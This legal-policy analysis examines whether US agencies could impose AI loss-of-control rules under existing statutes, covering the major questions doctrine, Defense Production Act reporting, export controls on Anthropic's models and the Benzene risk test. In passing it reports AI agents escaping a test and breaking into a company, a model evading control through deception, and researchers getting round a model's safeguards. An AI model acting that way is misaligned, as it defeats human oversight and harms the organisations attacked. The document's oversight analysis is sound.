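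Those votes could depend on a disagreement between Gorsuch and Barrett. Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional power to legislate, so a judge may have to reject even a natural reading of the statute if Congress did not speak clearly. Barrett treats it as part of reading words in context. In the student loan case, she gave the example of a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. A two-day trip to an amusement park would be fun, but most people would doubt that the parent meant to allow it.

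Gorsuch replied that common sense alone does not explain the example. He said the trip seems wrong because the babysitter is using someone else's authority, and that nobody would object if the other parent had taken the children. Barrett answered that the Constitution is part of the context, but that judges should not abandon a statute's most natural meaning to make Congress write more clearly. She would accept less obvious clues than she thinks Gorsuch would. That gives an agency more to argue from, such as a statute's structure or how officials have long used it, but it also makes her vote harder to predict.

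### Whether a graver danger helps the agency

Supporters of an AI rule could argue that Congress passes safety statutes to protect people, so the worse a danger is, the more likely Congress would have wanted the agency to address it. Nobody drafting a statute in 1975 could have explicitly mentioned AI models escaping human control. If judges insist on such wording, an agency can act against familiar hazards but not against new and larger ones.

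Several justices have accepted arguments of this kind. In the OSHA case, the dissenters relied partly on the scale of the pandemic. In *West Virginia*, Kagan wrote in dissent that climate change could cause mass migration and even the failure of states. She also argued, as she later did in *Loper Bright*, that Congress has good reason to delegate because it cannot foresee everything.

In *Learning Resources*, Roberts rejected the government's argument that courts should read emergency statutes broadly because they deal with the gravest matters. He answered that a statute can address major problems without granting every major power its words might cover. "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," he wrote. He also warned that emergency powers encourage officials to find emergencies. Dozens of emergencies under IEEPA remain in force, including one that dates from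 the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

Gorsuch added that Congress may find it almost impossible to take a power back. A president can veto any bill to remove it, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power* (Amar and Mazzone, 2026) finds this the most persuasive justification for the doctrine. Amar had made the same argument in a brief in the case. Kavanaugh replied that Congress can also restrain a president by controlling spending, but Amar and Mazzone think that tool is clumsy and may come too late.

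Roberts's answer shows that a grave danger does not by itself give an agency authority, but that doesn't mean the danger should count against the agency. The doctrine concerns the size of the power an agency claims, and an agency might need only a modest power to reduce an enormous danger. For example, the power to require a working way to shut down an AI system could be modest even if the disaster this prevents would be global.

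Just as power is hard to take back from an agency, wrongly denying it can be hard to correct when the risk is loss of control. If a court wrongly denies an agency power, Congress can grant it later, as it did with tobacco, but that remedy is useless if a permanent loss of control happens first. Gorsuch would likely reply that this is a reason for Congress to legislate now, since he sees slow deliberation as a purpose of the legislative process and not a defect. His reply is persuasive about who should decide, but it leaves the public exposed if Congress does nothing.

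In court, the agency would need evidence of a grave danger to justify the rule, but it would have to describe that danger without making its own power sound vast. If its lawyers write that control of AI will decide the future of the economy, the developers will quote them to argue that the rule decides a major question, just as Chief Justice Roberts quoted the government on trade deals worth $15 trillion.

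### Foreign affairs and national security

An administration might try to avoid the doctrine by presenting loss of control as a threat to national security. Kavanaugh's dissent offers some support for this. He wrote that the doctrine assumes Congress should not hand over major lawmaking power and normally intends to make major decisions itself. In his view, neither assumption holds in foreign affairs, where Congress has given presidents broad discretion since the founding. He added that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute.

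Tariffs were a plausible test of this argument because, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the President used them to pressure other countries. Roberts still refused the exception, at least for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. But he thought Kavanaugh's exception was far too wide, because the Court had applied the doctrine to climate change and COVID-19, which were also global threats.

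The imaginary AI rule would probably not qualify even under Kavanaugh's approach. It governs how companies in the United States test and operate their own models, and it does not depend on dealings with any foreign country. All three dissenters had voted against the government in *Nebraska*, although the statute there covered wars, military operations and national emergencies. Vladeck calls their votes inconsistent because he considers that statute as much a national security law as IEEPA. Their votes in *Nebraska* show that an agency cannot count on a national security purpose to escape the doctrine.

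The dispute matters more for AI measures aimed at other countries. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) sorts several of these measures by whether the President would have any power of his own to act if the statute did not authorize them. President Biden's 2023 order using IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese companies developing certain AI systems is among the most vulnerable to a major questions challenge. No president had used IEEPA that way before, and Del Terzo finds no independent presidential power over private investment.

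Export controls on advanced chips are in a stronger legal position, because Congress passed a more specific export control statute in 2018 and some chips have military uses. Del Terzo thinks the controls are weaker where they cover civilian technology. His ranking follows Gorsuch's theory, but no other justice joined Gorsuch's separate opinion. Many of these measures may never be challenged in court, because companies that depend on a regulator's goodwill are reluctant to sue it.

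### The imaginary rule, sign by sign

Suppose that the agency again bases its testing-and-shutdown rule on the invented 1975 statute about products that present an "unreasonable risk".

The agency's best argument is about cost. The lowest figure Roberts cited from the earlier cases was "billions of dollars in compliance costs", and tests on a small number of models might cost much less. Developers would reply that the main expense is delay, because a failed test could keep a valuable model off the market for months. The agency could reduce that expense by setting firm deadlines for its decisions. Developers might also point to how many people use AI models, but the rule would impose no duty on those users. OSHA's rule would have required vaccination or testing for 84 million people.

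Political controversy helps the developers' case, because Americans disagree sharply about whether and how the federal government should regulate AI. Members of Congress have also introduced bills to do so, including the one by Hawley and Blumenthal. Developers would argue that Congress has kept the decision for itself, as the Court concluded about coal. This inference is weaker if Congress has never voted on a similar rule, since a bill that sits in committee proves only that some members want a law.

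The agency would also be claiming a new power, since it would not have regulated AI models in the previous fifty years. It could fairly answer that for most of that time there was nothing to regulate. Inaction is good evidence that an agency lacks a power only if the agency had a chance to use it, as the Food and Drug Administration had with cigarettes for decades. But the Court counted it against OSHA that it had gone half a century without a similar rule, even though COVID-19 was new, so an agency regulating AI should expect judges to give its past inaction some weight.

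The provision's age weakens the agency's case, but the provision is not obscure, because setting safety standards for dangerous products would be the main purpose of the 1975 statute. That may not be enough, because Gorsuch wrote that general wording in an important statute can also fail to authorize an extraordinary power. IEEPA was an important statute that presidents had used more than 70 times. As Del Terzo explains, the problem there was that a tariff is a tax, and taxing is a different kind of power from regulating. The imaginary rule avoids that problem, since testing and emergency shutdown are ordinary subjects for a product safety standard.

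Expertise depends on which agency issues the rule. If its staff specialize in testing toys and heaters, developers will compare it to the CDC regulating housing. The agency could hire AI specialists, but judges also consider the mission Congress gave it. A regulator that stayed within its own industry would have a much easier case. For example, a railroad safety agency could require a manual override for AI that controls trains, and it could cite *Biden v. Missouri* because it already regulates how railroads control their trains. That rule would not address a general-purpose model that escapes from a developer's computers.

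A court would probably treat the rule as a major question, mainly because a general product agency would be entering a new and disputed field. The agency would have a serious argument otherwise because the rule's direct cost is low, and it could strengthen that argument by covering few models and letting developers choose the tests. If the court still found the question major, Gorsuch would probably not find the words "product" and "unreasonable risk" clear enough to authorize the rule. Barrett might be persuaded if the rest of the statute supported the agency's reading.

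### Licensing, and the critics of the doctrine

A licensing scheme would be much harder to defend than a testing duty. Anderljung and colleagues included licensing among the ways a government could enforce safety standards for the most capable models. Under such a scheme, companies would need the agency's permission to deploy a large model, so officials would decide which of the industry's main products reached the public. Licensing under the 1975 statute would also differ in kind from setting a standard, much as taxing differs from regulating.

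One of Gorsuch's historical examples is an 1857 Alabama court decision about a liquor license. The town of Cahaba charged $1,000 for a license to sell liquor and imprisoned James Burnett for not paying the fine for selling without one. The town's charter expressly allowed it to license liquor sellers, but the court ruled for Burnett because the fee amounted to a ban, which the charter did not expressly allow. AI developers could argue that even an agency with clear power to license models cannot set conditions that no model can meet.

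AI licensing would therefore very likely trigger the major questions doctrine if the agency relied on an old, general statute. This isn't certain, because the justices have no fixed test for what counts as major and disagree about how clear Congress must be. A rule that triggers the doctrine can still survive if Congress clearly authorized it. If Congress passed a law telling an agency to license large AI models, the agency would have that authorization, and the size of the power would not matter under this doctrine.

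Critics would remove or narrow the major questions doctrine. Kagan accused the majority in *West Virginia* of abandoning statutory text when it disliked the result, and she wrote in *Learning Resources* that the Court had used the doctrine to cancel broad powers that Congress had granted. Vladeck suspects that Gorsuch really objects to delegation itself. In Vladeck's account, Gorsuch failed to revive the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on how much lawmaking power Congress may hand over, and now pursues the same end by reading statutes narrowly.

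Gorsuch denies that the major questions doctrine is a recent invention. He cites English and American cases going back to the eighteenth century, including one where a company of knife makers seized a member's forks without express authority from Parliament. He also sees the 1980 *Benzene* decision as a forerunner, because four justices doubted that Congress would have given the Secretary of Labor unprecedented power over industry without a clear mandate. In his view, *Chevron* deference obscured this tradition for a few decades, and the Court has now returned to it.

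Barrett accepts that these cases show how people have long understood delegated power. But she reads the Supreme Court's early cases as attempts to interpret a statute, not as permission to override it. Her reading seems the fairer conclusion from the history Gorsuch describes. That history supports skepticism when an agency claims an extraordinary power, but it does not prove that judges may reject the best reading of a statute.

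A court could still strike down an AI rule even if the critics prevailed. Kagan would still ask what the 1975 statute covers and whether Congress was likely to delegate such a power, and she might decide that an AI model is not a "product". The outcome under her approach would depend heavily on how much judgment Congress gave the agency. Vladeck defends the dissents in the earlier cases partly because the statutes on evictions and student loans let officials decide what was necessary, while IEEPA gives the President a list of specific actions. An agency whose statute lets it decide what is necessary would have a good chance with the critics, even though the majority ruled against agencies that relied on such wording.

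The doctrine can also help an administration that does not want to regulate. EPA recently repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and its greenhouse gas rules for motor vehicles, although the Supreme Court had held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that these gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. According to a law firm's note published by Mondaq, one of EPA's reasons was that the major questions doctrine barred it from claiming the power to regulate them. The dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court in a year or two, according to the note. Officials who opposed the imaginary AI rule could give the same reason for rejecting a petition to adopt it.

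## Testing existing federal powers over AI models

Congress has never given an agency general power over AI models, so officials who want to act must look to laws on war production, trade, national emergencies, consumer protection or workplace safety. Five of these laws contain wording that might reach a developer:

| Statute | Operative words | What officials might require |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950, section 705 | The President may "require such reports" as are "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act | Reports on training, security and test results |
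| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce may set "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security | A license before any foreign person gets a model |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) | In a declared emergency, the President may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions with a foreign link | Safety evaluations before a developer sells access abroad |
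| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Companies may not engage in "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" | Safety practices, outside audits or deletion of a model, one company at a time |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 | Workplaces must be free from "recognized hazards" that are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm" to employees | Protections for the developer's own staff |

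*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo by the Institute for Law & AI, lists all of these except the workplace statute as promising routes to federal oversight. It deliberately includes doubtful powers and doesn't estimate whether any would survive a lawsuit. It also says that a full system for tracking and licensing advanced models would almost certainly need a new law.

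### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the government could make private industry supply what the military needed. In October 2023, President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require continuing reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models partly by their potential for serious harm. It addressed loss of control by including, as one example, a model that could evade human control through deception.

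Developers had to report how they trained and protected such a model, who held its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and how it performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Commerce announced on social media that it had begun requiring reports by January 29, 2024, but LawAI found no published details.

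In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regulation to make the duty permanent. Developers would have reported every quarter on training runs above the threshold and on very large computing clusters, including those they planned for the next six months. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and the reporting duty ended with the order.

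Trump withdrew the instruction to collect reports but left in place the Commerce Department's authority to require them. LawAI traces that authority, under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, to an earlier executive order that delegated the President's information-gathering power to the department. A later administration could therefore try to restore the reporting requirement without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. Congress has to renew the Act every few years, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

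The strongest objection is that the reports had too little to do with the Act's purpose. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, notes that the President may collect information only to administer the Act or to study whether industry can support the national defense. The Act defines national defense broadly, to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. But Mehra argues that presidents have used the Act to secure scarce goods, whereas AI is not scarce and Biden's order seemed designed to inform future regulation. Mehra also thinks the reporting duty might raise a major question, partly because reporting could delay products and partly because state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024.

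LawAI considers it legally dubious to claim that the Act covers only production and not restriction. But it concedes that an open-ended reporting duty was unusual, because Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-time industry surveys. Section 705 is still a reasonable basis for a narrow reporting duty. Reports do not stop a company from doing anything, and they cost little compared with the student loan or tariff programs that the Supreme Court struck down.

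Mehra would accept a disclosure order that addressed specific threats and was directly connected to defense needs. Loss of control could hardly meet those conditions when almost all the evidence came from experiments. Since July 2026, an agency has been able to cite AI agents that broke into a real company, but it would still have to connect that kind of behavior to critical infrastructure or another part of the statutory definition.

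Even a successful reporting rule would do only part of what the imaginary rule would do. Section 705 could help officials obtain the results of loss-of-control tests, but it gives them no obvious way to make a developer pass those tests or install a means of shutdown. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that even making a developer hand over a model for government vetting does not fit neatly into the Act. They regard the Act's information-gathering powers as administrative tools for carrying out the rest of the statute.

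Title I of the Act contains a stronger power, to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the national defense. LawAI suggests that officials could, in theory, reserve scarce AI chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, not even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it to license AI would very likely draw a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

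Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for the national defense, with the President's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for carrying those agreements out. According to LawAI, developers could use it to adopt common safety standards or agree on a pace for larger training runs. That could reduce the pressure to race, but any company could refuse to join.

### Foreign transactions

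IEEPA gives the President more forceful tools, but only over dealings with a foreign link. Biden's 2023 order used it to require checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. A rule BIS proposed in January 2024 would require those companies to verify these customers' identities and report transactions that could produce a model useful for malicious cyber activity. LawAI thinks the President might also be able to use IEEPA to require American developers to complete safety evaluations before selling AI subscriptions abroad.

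IEEPA would be hard to use for a domestic loss-of-control rule because it covers only a threat that originates "in whole or in substantial part outside the United States". The Hugging Face incident, for example, began in a test at an American company. Officials could cite the risk that foreign hackers might steal or misuse a model, but that risk is different from the danger posed by the model's own behavior. The tariff ruling in *Learning Resources* also makes courts less likely to read IEEPA's general verbs broadly.

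IEEPA also bars the President from restricting "informational materials". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that an AI model and its answers may qualify. Model weights are harder to classify because people cannot read them like a book. LawAI treats the question as unsettled, while Ball and Frazier conclude that courts would probably reject using IEEPA to make American companies submit to vetting.

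### Consumers and employees

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a foreign connection. LawAI suggests that the agency could treat careless development or release of a model as an unfair practice, much as it has treated careless protection of personal data. Most of its data security cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits. In several, companies also had to delete models built with illegally collected data. Similar cases against AI developers could produce something like a safety rule, applied company by company.

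The FTC can declare a practice unfair only if it causes or is "likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it (15 U.S.C. 45(n)). A catastrophic loss of control would be a substantial injury, and consumers could do little to avoid it. The FTC would find it harder to prove that a particular company's practice is likely to cause such an injury.

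In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed patient data, the FTC interpreted "likely" to include severe harm with a low probability, so a practice that risked such harm could be unfair. A federal appeals court doubted that interpretation when it temporarily blocked the FTC's order. The court threw out the order in 2018, but for a different reason: it required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. An order that only required an AI developer to be reasonably safe could fail for the same reason.

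An industry-wide rule would be harder still. The FTC may propose a rule against an unfair practice only if it has reason to believe the practice is "prevalent". It might be able to show that developers commonly deploy models without adequate tests, but it could not show that loss-of-control catastrophes are common. The agency would therefore have to define the unfair practice as unsafe deployment and show that such deployment meets the injury test.

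*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) creates another difficulty by making any FTC rule on AI dependent on the President's support. The FTC Act had allowed the President to remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The ruling ended that protection after President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter. But a President who favors regulation can also press the commission to pursue it.

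According to a legal note on Mondaq, two justices also criticized section 5 itself in their opinions. Chief Justice Roberts called unfairness and deception a "startlingly abstract" idea, and Justice Gorsuch criticized the FTC's power over them more sharply. Jeff Sovern, a law professor, replied that section 45(n) gives the commission some guidance. The remarks were unnecessary to the holding and do not bind lower courts, but they would encourage developers to challenge a broad AI rule under the major questions or nondelegation doctrine.

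The Occupational Safety and Health Act is also a poor fit, because it protects employees at work, and most of the people at risk from a severe loss of control would be outside the developer's workplace. OSHA could plausibly require an emergency stop on AI-controlled machinery that might injure staff, but it would struggle under the Act to protect the public from a model that attacks outside computers. To issue a new standard, OSHA must also find a significant risk.

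In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court said that OSHA could not make most large employers require vaccination or testing, but that it could regulate researchers who work with the COVID-19 virus, because their work carries unusual danger. The same reasoning might apply to AI researchers, but only if their work exposes them to a greater danger than everyone else faces. An AI catastrophe that threatens the whole population would not meet that condition merely because it began in a laboratory.

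### Eighteen days of export controls

The government used the remaining statute in June 2026 to cut off two models that were already in use. Under export rules, BIS can send a company an is-informed letter telling it that it needs a license for specified exports. BIS had already used such letters for advanced chips. The rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

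On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company would need a license before giving any foreign person access, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, under which Commerce may place temporary controls on new technologies that national security depends on.
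- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, under which BIS may require a license if it finds too great a risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), had about 90 minutes to comply. The letter restricted foreign access, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide.

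The government's stated concern was foreign misuse of the models' cyber capabilities, not loss of control. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic later said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

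Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called for a fair and transparent process set by statute. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

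On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce to explain the legal and factual basis for its restriction on Anthropic (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capabilities, whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process in the export statute, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

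Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington. It argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the government's power under the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic negotiated with the administration instead of suing.

On June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as crediting the company with "significant progress" in its discussions with the government.

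On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirements for both models. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic had committed to detect security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 began returning to users gradually, while Mythos 5 went first to American organizations.

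Legion then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case produced no ruling on whether Commerce had the power it claimed. Spencer Fane represented Legion, which may explain some of the firm's sharp criticism of the government, but its account of the dismissal is straightforward.

### Whether model access is an export

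That power was doubtful because a person who uses an AI model over the internet normally receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. In the Mondaq version of its analysis, Mayer Brown notes that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

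Commerce could answer that repeated access may let a foreign developer copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and using them to train another model. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this possibility does not make ordinary access a release of technology. The export rules do not treat giving a foreign person in the United States the runnable version of a program as a release of its source code, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that version.

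The letter's second ground was also too narrow for the order Lutnick issued. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users tied to specified countries. Fear of Russian or Chinese intelligence could justify controls on some users, but not obviously a ban on a Canadian law firm's employee or a French engineer at Anthropic. Mayer Brown found a public factual basis for concern about the models' offensive abilities, but no precedent for using this provision to ban every foreign person worldwide.

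Even if Commerce could treat access as an export, the First Amendment might limit further controls. In the 1990s, federal courts protected source code as expression in disputes over encryption exports. LawAI thinks the government would have a stronger case for controlling model weights, because weights operate a computer but do not communicate ideas to a person. Current export rules also generally exempt published software, so they would do little to stop a developer from releasing an open model.

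### The exemption from ordinary review

A developer that sued over an ordinary safety rule could raise these arguments under the APA, but most of the APA does not apply to export controls. Justia's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* (2024) exempts functions under the export-control subchapter from APA sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706, with limited exceptions.

Section 553 of the APA contains the notice-and-comment procedure, and sections 701 through 706 give people the right to judicial review. Section 706 contains both the arbitrary-and-capricious test and the instruction that courts decide legal questions, which the Supreme Court relied on in *Loper Bright*. Because these sections do not apply to export orders, a company challenging an order cannot use the APA to demand a comment period or ask a judge to examine whether Commerce reasoned properly from its evidence.

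Congress used a similar exemption in an earlier export law. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) said that licensing decisions under that law were final and unreviewable, and that its rules were exempt from judicial review and the APA's comment requirements. Under the present statute, a company can still bring a constitutional claim or try to show that an agency acted entirely outside its statutory power.

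A claim that an agency exceeded its power is hard to win when Congress has closed off ordinary review. In 2025, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a football team's long throw when it has almost no chance left. Legion might have won on the unusual claim that remote access was an export, but it would probably have had to show more than that Commerce's reading of the statute was the weaker one.

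Despite the APA exemption, Commerce must still meet the export statute's own requirements. The House members cited a provision that requires interagency work and public notice before Commerce controls an emerging technology. Commerce may have thought that its second legal ground let it skip those steps. Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Without a court ruling, it is unclear whether Commerce could combine the two grounds this way.

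Commerce also avoided the ordinary White House cost-benefit review, because that review applies to rules, not to a license requirement addressed to one company. Officials therefore used one of the powers least subject to the tests an agency must pass before it issues a safety rule. Commerce shut off two widely used models in an evening, while the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change its soot standard.

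A national security decision can fail when a judge examines its basis under ordinary review. In a separate dispute, which involved a different measure and different law, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the department's views on AI, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's administrative record as "slim".

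### Executive Order 14409 and the power to ask

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to review advanced models. Developers could give officials access for up to 30 days before a public release, mainly so they could examine cyber capabilities and other national security concerns. Officials and developers could also choose trusted partners to receive early access. The order directed agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which systems counted as "covered frontier models".

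Trump did not claim the power to make developers take part. According to the text quoted by Spencer Fane, the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Voluntary review avoids most of the statutory difficulties of a binding rule because a company can agree to tests that an agency could not order, though the company can also stop cooperating.

Ball and Frazier had proposed a similar voluntary process in May, in which developers would give new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before release. If CAISI's tests found a serious cyber danger, the government's cybersecurity agency could help companies and public bodies prepare. Some emergency powers would require the cybersecurity agency to find that a specific significant incident was likely to happen imminently, which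 would be difficult for an AI catastrophe with no known probability or date.

Ball and Frazier rejected the idea that the President could use the Defense Production Act, IEEPA or the Communications Act of 1934 to require every leading developer to submit a model for vetting before release. LawAI lists all three laws as possible tools and calls two of them particularly promising, but it was looking for powers that might accomplish parts of an oversight system, such as collecting reports or restricting foreign sales.

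On that narrower question, Ball and Frazier have the better argument. None of the statutes they consider clearly authorizes a general vetting requirement, and a court could demand clear authorization under the major questions doctrine. LawAI is more persuasive about reporting, because section 705 expressly covers information gathering. LawAI also listed export controls, which were not on Ball and Frazier's shortlist. Commerce used export controls against Anthropic five weeks later.

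The threat of export controls makes the review less voluntary in practice. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview and worked with it on risks before the June letter arrived. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how officials could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

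This pressure might get officials access to a model when they have no clear power to demand it. It helps less with loss of control, because export controls can restrict foreign access but do not expressly require a developer to test how a model behaves or keep a way to shut it down. Export controls may also become less likely to cause a complete shutdown as companies learn to identify users' nationalities. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has already changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this information.

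The voluntary process also shares a gap with the imaginary rule because it focuses on public releases. A 30-day preview would not have alerted the government to OpenAI's internal prototype before the Hugging Face breach, and an export license for the prototype would not have required OpenAI to monitor the test in which its agents escaped.

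## Showing a significant risk: the Benzene decision

Since a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, a chemical used to make motor fuels, solvents and pesticides, OSHA has had to find a significant risk before it sets a standard. OSHA had cut the amount of benzene allowed in workplace air by 90%. The Court struck down the new limit because the agency had not properly found that the old one left workers in significant danger. The justices disagreed about what an agency may do when scientists cannot measure a risk, and an agency regulating AI loss of control would face the same disagreement.

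### Ten parts per million to one

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice John Paul Stevens (1980) recounted how OSHA arrived at the new limit. Since 1971, OSHA had allowed employers up to 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm), averaged over a working day. By the late 1970s, the industry did not dispute that benzene causes leukemia. But the evidence came from people who had breathed far more than 10 ppm, such as the Turkish shoemakers in one set of studies, who had worked in 150 to 650 ppm.

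A study of 748 workers at two Ohio plants found seven leukemia deaths when about 1.4 would be normal. The researchers first reported that the workers had mostly breathed 15 ppm of benzene or less, and OSHA responded in 1977 by setting an emergency limit of 1 ppm. Older records then showed levels well over 100 ppm at one of the plants. An appeals court blocked the emergency limit, and in February 1978 OSHA issued nearly the same rule as a permanent standard.

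OSHA had very little direct evidence about leukemia at 10 ppm of benzene. In a Dow Chemical study, three of 594 workers had died of leukemia, when 0.2 deaths were expected, after breathing no more than 2 to 9 ppm. All three had probably worked with other cancer-causing chemicals, according to the study, which found no leukemia deaths among workers who breathed much more benzene.

OSHA relied mainly on its general policy for carcinogens. Unless someone had demonstrated a safe level, it assumed that none existed and set the limit as low as the industry could achieve without being ruined. Under this policy, OSHA didn't need to know how dangerous 10 ppm was. It asked the public to comment on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm posed a significant risk.

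OSHA expected employers to spend $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on other first-year costs, and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among roughly 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected his estimate, saying that the number of lives saved might be "appreciable" but that nobody could calculate it.

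### The plurality's test

The case depended on two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Section 3(8) defines a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Section 6(b)(5) requires OSHA, when regulating toxic materials and harmful physical agents, to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health. The government argued that section 6(b)(5) controlled the case and required OSHA to remove any risk of serious harm, however small, unless doing so would ruin an industry.

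Stevens disagreed, writing that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking of either as unsafe. Section 3(8) therefore requires OSHA to find, before it issues any permanent standard, that a workplace presents a significant risk and that a change in practices would eliminate or reduce it. The requirement in section 6(b)(5) to choose the most protective feasible standard applies only after OSHA has made these findings.

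He also considered what Congress intended in 1970. A Senate committee had discussed 50,000 insulation workers, 20,000 of whom were likely to die from breathing asbestos. During the debates, Congress narrowed the bill to cover "material" harm to health rather than "any" harm, after a senator complained that the bill promised a utopia free from hazards.

Stevens then put the burden of proof on OSHA. The agency had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. OSHA had instead made the industry prove that a safe level existed, which nobody could do.

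Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly insignificant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapor will be fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens did not set a threshold between them. He left that to OSHA in the first instance and accepted that the agency's decision would rest largely on policy.

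Even the industry's estimate comes close to Stevens's second example. Two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers would be 15 deaths over a 45-year career, or one worker in 2,000. OSHA might have defended its rule by finding a risk of that size significant. Stevens considered that possibility but concluded that the agency had not made that finding.

### Room for caution

OSHA warned that this test would force it to wait for workers to die before acting. Stevens replied that the agency did not need an exact probability or anything close to scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported those assumptions. An agency could therefore rely on a respectable minority of scientists.

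OSHA could use a scientifically supported assumption to estimate a risk, but it still had to decide whether that risk was significant. For example, it could assume that risk falls in proportion to exposure, estimate the danger at 10 ppm from deaths at higher levels, and decide whether the result was significant. In 1978, OSHA instead used its assumption that no level of a carcinogen is safe to avoid that decision. Stevens rejected this policy even though the assumption also had scientific support.

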